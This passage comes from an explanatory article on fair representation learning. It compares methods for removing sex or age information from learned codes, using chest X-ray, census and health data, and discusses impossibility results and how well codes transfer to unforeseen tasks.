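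On the X-rays, removing information about sex lowered the AUC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the equalized-odds gap. The base rates were closer together here, with edema in about 21 percent of the women's images and 31 percent of the men's, and cardiomegaly in about 9 and 16 percent. Sex is also easy to recognize from the anatomy in a chest X-ray, and much of that information probably has nothing to do with either disease. This agrees with Jones and colleagues, who found that removal did the least harm where the attribute was easiest to predict.

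The equalized-odds gap was smaller at a medium removal setting (0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly) than at the strongest setting (0.05 for both). Removal was also incomplete, since new classifiers could still predict sex with an AUC above 0.6.

Parikh and colleagues also compared many removal methods on the edema task, this time with unaltered base rates. The ranges cover the settings they tried for each method, with one training run per setting:

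| Method | AUC for edema | Audit AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2013 clustering method | 0.83–0.84 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.77–0.84 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt penalty | 0.77–0.82 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Obliviator | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Only a modified disease score | 0.83 | 0.51 |

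Among the methods that release a whole code, those that came close to hiding sex predicted edema less well. Releasing a single disease score, modified without using the patient's sex, gave the best combination of hiding sex and predicting edema. But an edema score is little use to a buyer who wants to predict something else, so this approach works best when a general-purpose representation isn't needed.

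An adversarial method in the same paper reduced the equalized-odds gap for edema from 0.10 to 0.03, even though sex remained almost fully recoverable, with an audit AUC of 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits of removal come from methods like this, which change the predictions without removing the attribute. If so, a bureau can't expect the same benefits from a method that does remove the attribute.

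### Removal within each outcome class

Removing information about sex only within each outcome class is a weaker requirement. The code must have the same distribution for men and women with the same outcome Y, but its overall distribution may differ between the groups. Meeting this requirement guarantees equalized odds.

It also avoids the conflict with base rates. In the credit card example, the code could be the outcome itself, whether a customer would use the card. The bank then makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, while the offer rates stay at 30 and 10 percent. An adversary can predict sex from this code with a balanced accuracy of at most 60 percent.

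In the table, this kind of removal kept the AUC within 0.03 of ordinary training and reduced the equalized-odds gap on every task except communities and crime, where one group had fewer than 80 records in an outcome class. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's list of individual runs gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, compared with 0.08 in the table, and about 0.12 on COMPAS, compared with 0.04. The list may describe different settings, but by its figures the method widened the gap on Adult relative to ordinary training and barely narrowed it on COMPAS. The X-ray results don't have this discrepancy.

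The outcome classes can also hide differences that matter. Suppose women with edema tend to have more severe cases than men when they reach the hospital. To match the codes of women and men with edema, the encoder has to give a severe case in a woman the same code as a milder case in a man. The code would then mislead a doctor who uses it to decide whom to treat first.

The main limitation for a bureau is that the method needs Y, and equalized odds for one outcome does not guarantee equalized odds for another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that, except in trivial cases, no code can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions for both. Suppose a second buyer wants to know who will move house, and moving is equally common in both groups and unrelated to card use. A code that predicts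 card use perfectly lets this buyer select the card users instead. Among the people who will move, the buyer then selects 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. *Fair Representation* reaches the related conclusion that one code can exactly satisfy seven group fairness conditions only when the groups' base rates are equal.

### Owners who cannot control the users

Removal is better justified when a data owner, such as the credit bureau, can't control the models its buyers build. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) designed FRG for this situation.

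McNamara and colleagues define the cost of mistrust as the extra loss, counting both prediction errors and unfairness, that this arrangement causes compared with one trusted party making decisions from the original records. The cost is zero if cleaning never merges people who should get different decisions. If the outcome and the group both change only gradually between similar records, the cost is at most proportional to the average reconstruction error, so a faithful code limits what honest buyers lose through the bureau's distrust. In their experiments, the cost rose with the removal weight.

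Independence between Z and S holds for a particular set of customers and may not hold at a bank branch that attracts different ones. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the population can change freely, only constant decisions are certain to satisfy demographic parity. Parikh and colleagues studied a milder change by training codes on data with equal base rates and testing them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with full removal, while the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.05 or less with removal within outcome classes, because the change affected only how many people belonged to each class. A bureau therefore has to repeat its audit for each buyer's customers, which reduces the benefit of cleaning the data only once.

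### Tasks that nobody knew in advance

The other argument for a general-purpose code is that it serves tasks the bureau did not foresee. LAFTR's results on ten later tasks gave this some early support, but most papers since then have tested their codes on the task they used in training. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a test can't show whether a code is reusable, because replacing the code with the classifier's yes-or-no prediction would give the same score. That two-valued code would even make it easier to check the fairness of every possible classifier, but it would be useless for other tasks.

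They built a benchmark, TransFair, from US census records, with sex as S, and the Heritage Health data, with age as S. Each dataset has one training task and four later tasks. The labels of the later tasks match those of the training task for 55 to 86 percent of people in the census data and 50 to 70 percent in the health data. One would expect unrelated labels to match for 50 percent.

Pouget and colleagues trained five methods on the training task alone, including FARE, Fair Normalizing Flows, and the methods of Moyer et al. and Gupta et al. All five did reasonably well on later tasks that resembled the training task and much worse on the others. On the health data, some classifiers for unrelated tasks had larger demographic parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original records with no fairness method. This is probably because the codes kept mainly what helped predict the training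 target, a health index closely related to age. A classifier for an unrelated condition would then have had little to use except the remaining traces of age.

When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each later task, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on all of them. The records therefore contained the information these tasks needed, but training on one label had discarded it.

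They then trained three of the methods on reconstruction instead of the label. For FARE, they chose the tree's questions so that customers in the same leaf have similar records. Its results improved significantly on tasks unrelated to the training task but worsened on closely related ones. The other two methods, both neural, improved slightly on some tasks, but their codes remained poor on others, including the health task least related to the training label. The best available evidence that reconstruction helps with unforeseen tasks is therefore mixed.

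FARE may also lose its guarantee in gaining this benefit. The original method used at most 200 leaves, while the reconstruction version used up to 12,800, because describing whole records takes more codes than predicting one label. Above 200 leaves, the program generally cannot compute a certificate because each leaf contains too few people. A bureau may have to choose between a code that serves more buyers and one with a proven limit on unfairness.

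### Training without a decoder

For a bureau that knows its buyers' task, the contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues is the most developed alternative to a decoder. Its objective is to maximize

I(Y;Z | S) − β · [ I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S) ]

The expression in brackets equals the leakage, by the identity from the section on small codes. A decoder would normally estimate the last term, but here a scoring function estimates it by picking out a person's own code from the codes in their group. If the function always picks the right code out of 128, the estimate is log₂ 128, or 7 bits. It can't go higher, however many bits the record contains, so the encoder gains nothing from storing details beyond what distinguishes these people.

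The label term also differs from the usual I(Y;Z) because it is conditioned on S. If the groups are equal in size, a code that contains only a customer's sex carries about 0.05 bits of information about card use, because men use the card more often. An objective that includes I(Y;Z) rewards the encoder for this leak. The conditional version, I(Y;Z | S), does not, because sex adds no information once S is known. However, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional version can reward a code that is informative only to someone who knows S, like the coin that the encoder turned over for one group.

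They compared methods by the area above the curve of decision gap against accuracy, scaled so that 1 is the best possible value. Every code had eight numbers, and a small neural network made the predictions:

| Method | Decoder | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | No | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | Yes | 0.182 | 0.191 |
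| Roy and Boddeti | No | 0.144 | 0 |

The contrastive method did best on both datasets, with a much larger lead on Heritage Health. Part of the lead comes from the label term. In a separate test on Adult, switching from I(Y;Z) to I(Y;Z | S) sharply reduced the decision gap with only a slight loss of accuracy. Replacing the decoder with the contrastive estimate also reduced the gap, as the section on small codes described. But omitting the decoder can't explain the whole lead, since Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy adversary also has no decoder and did worst.

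These results are for the task that supplied the label. On TransFair, the contrastive method was one of the five that performed poorly on unrelated tasks, even though its objective also rewards keeping other details in the record. A bureau with one known buyer and several unknown ones might therefore combine a label with reconstruction. Pouget and colleagues suggest such combinations, but their experiments compared only the two extremes.
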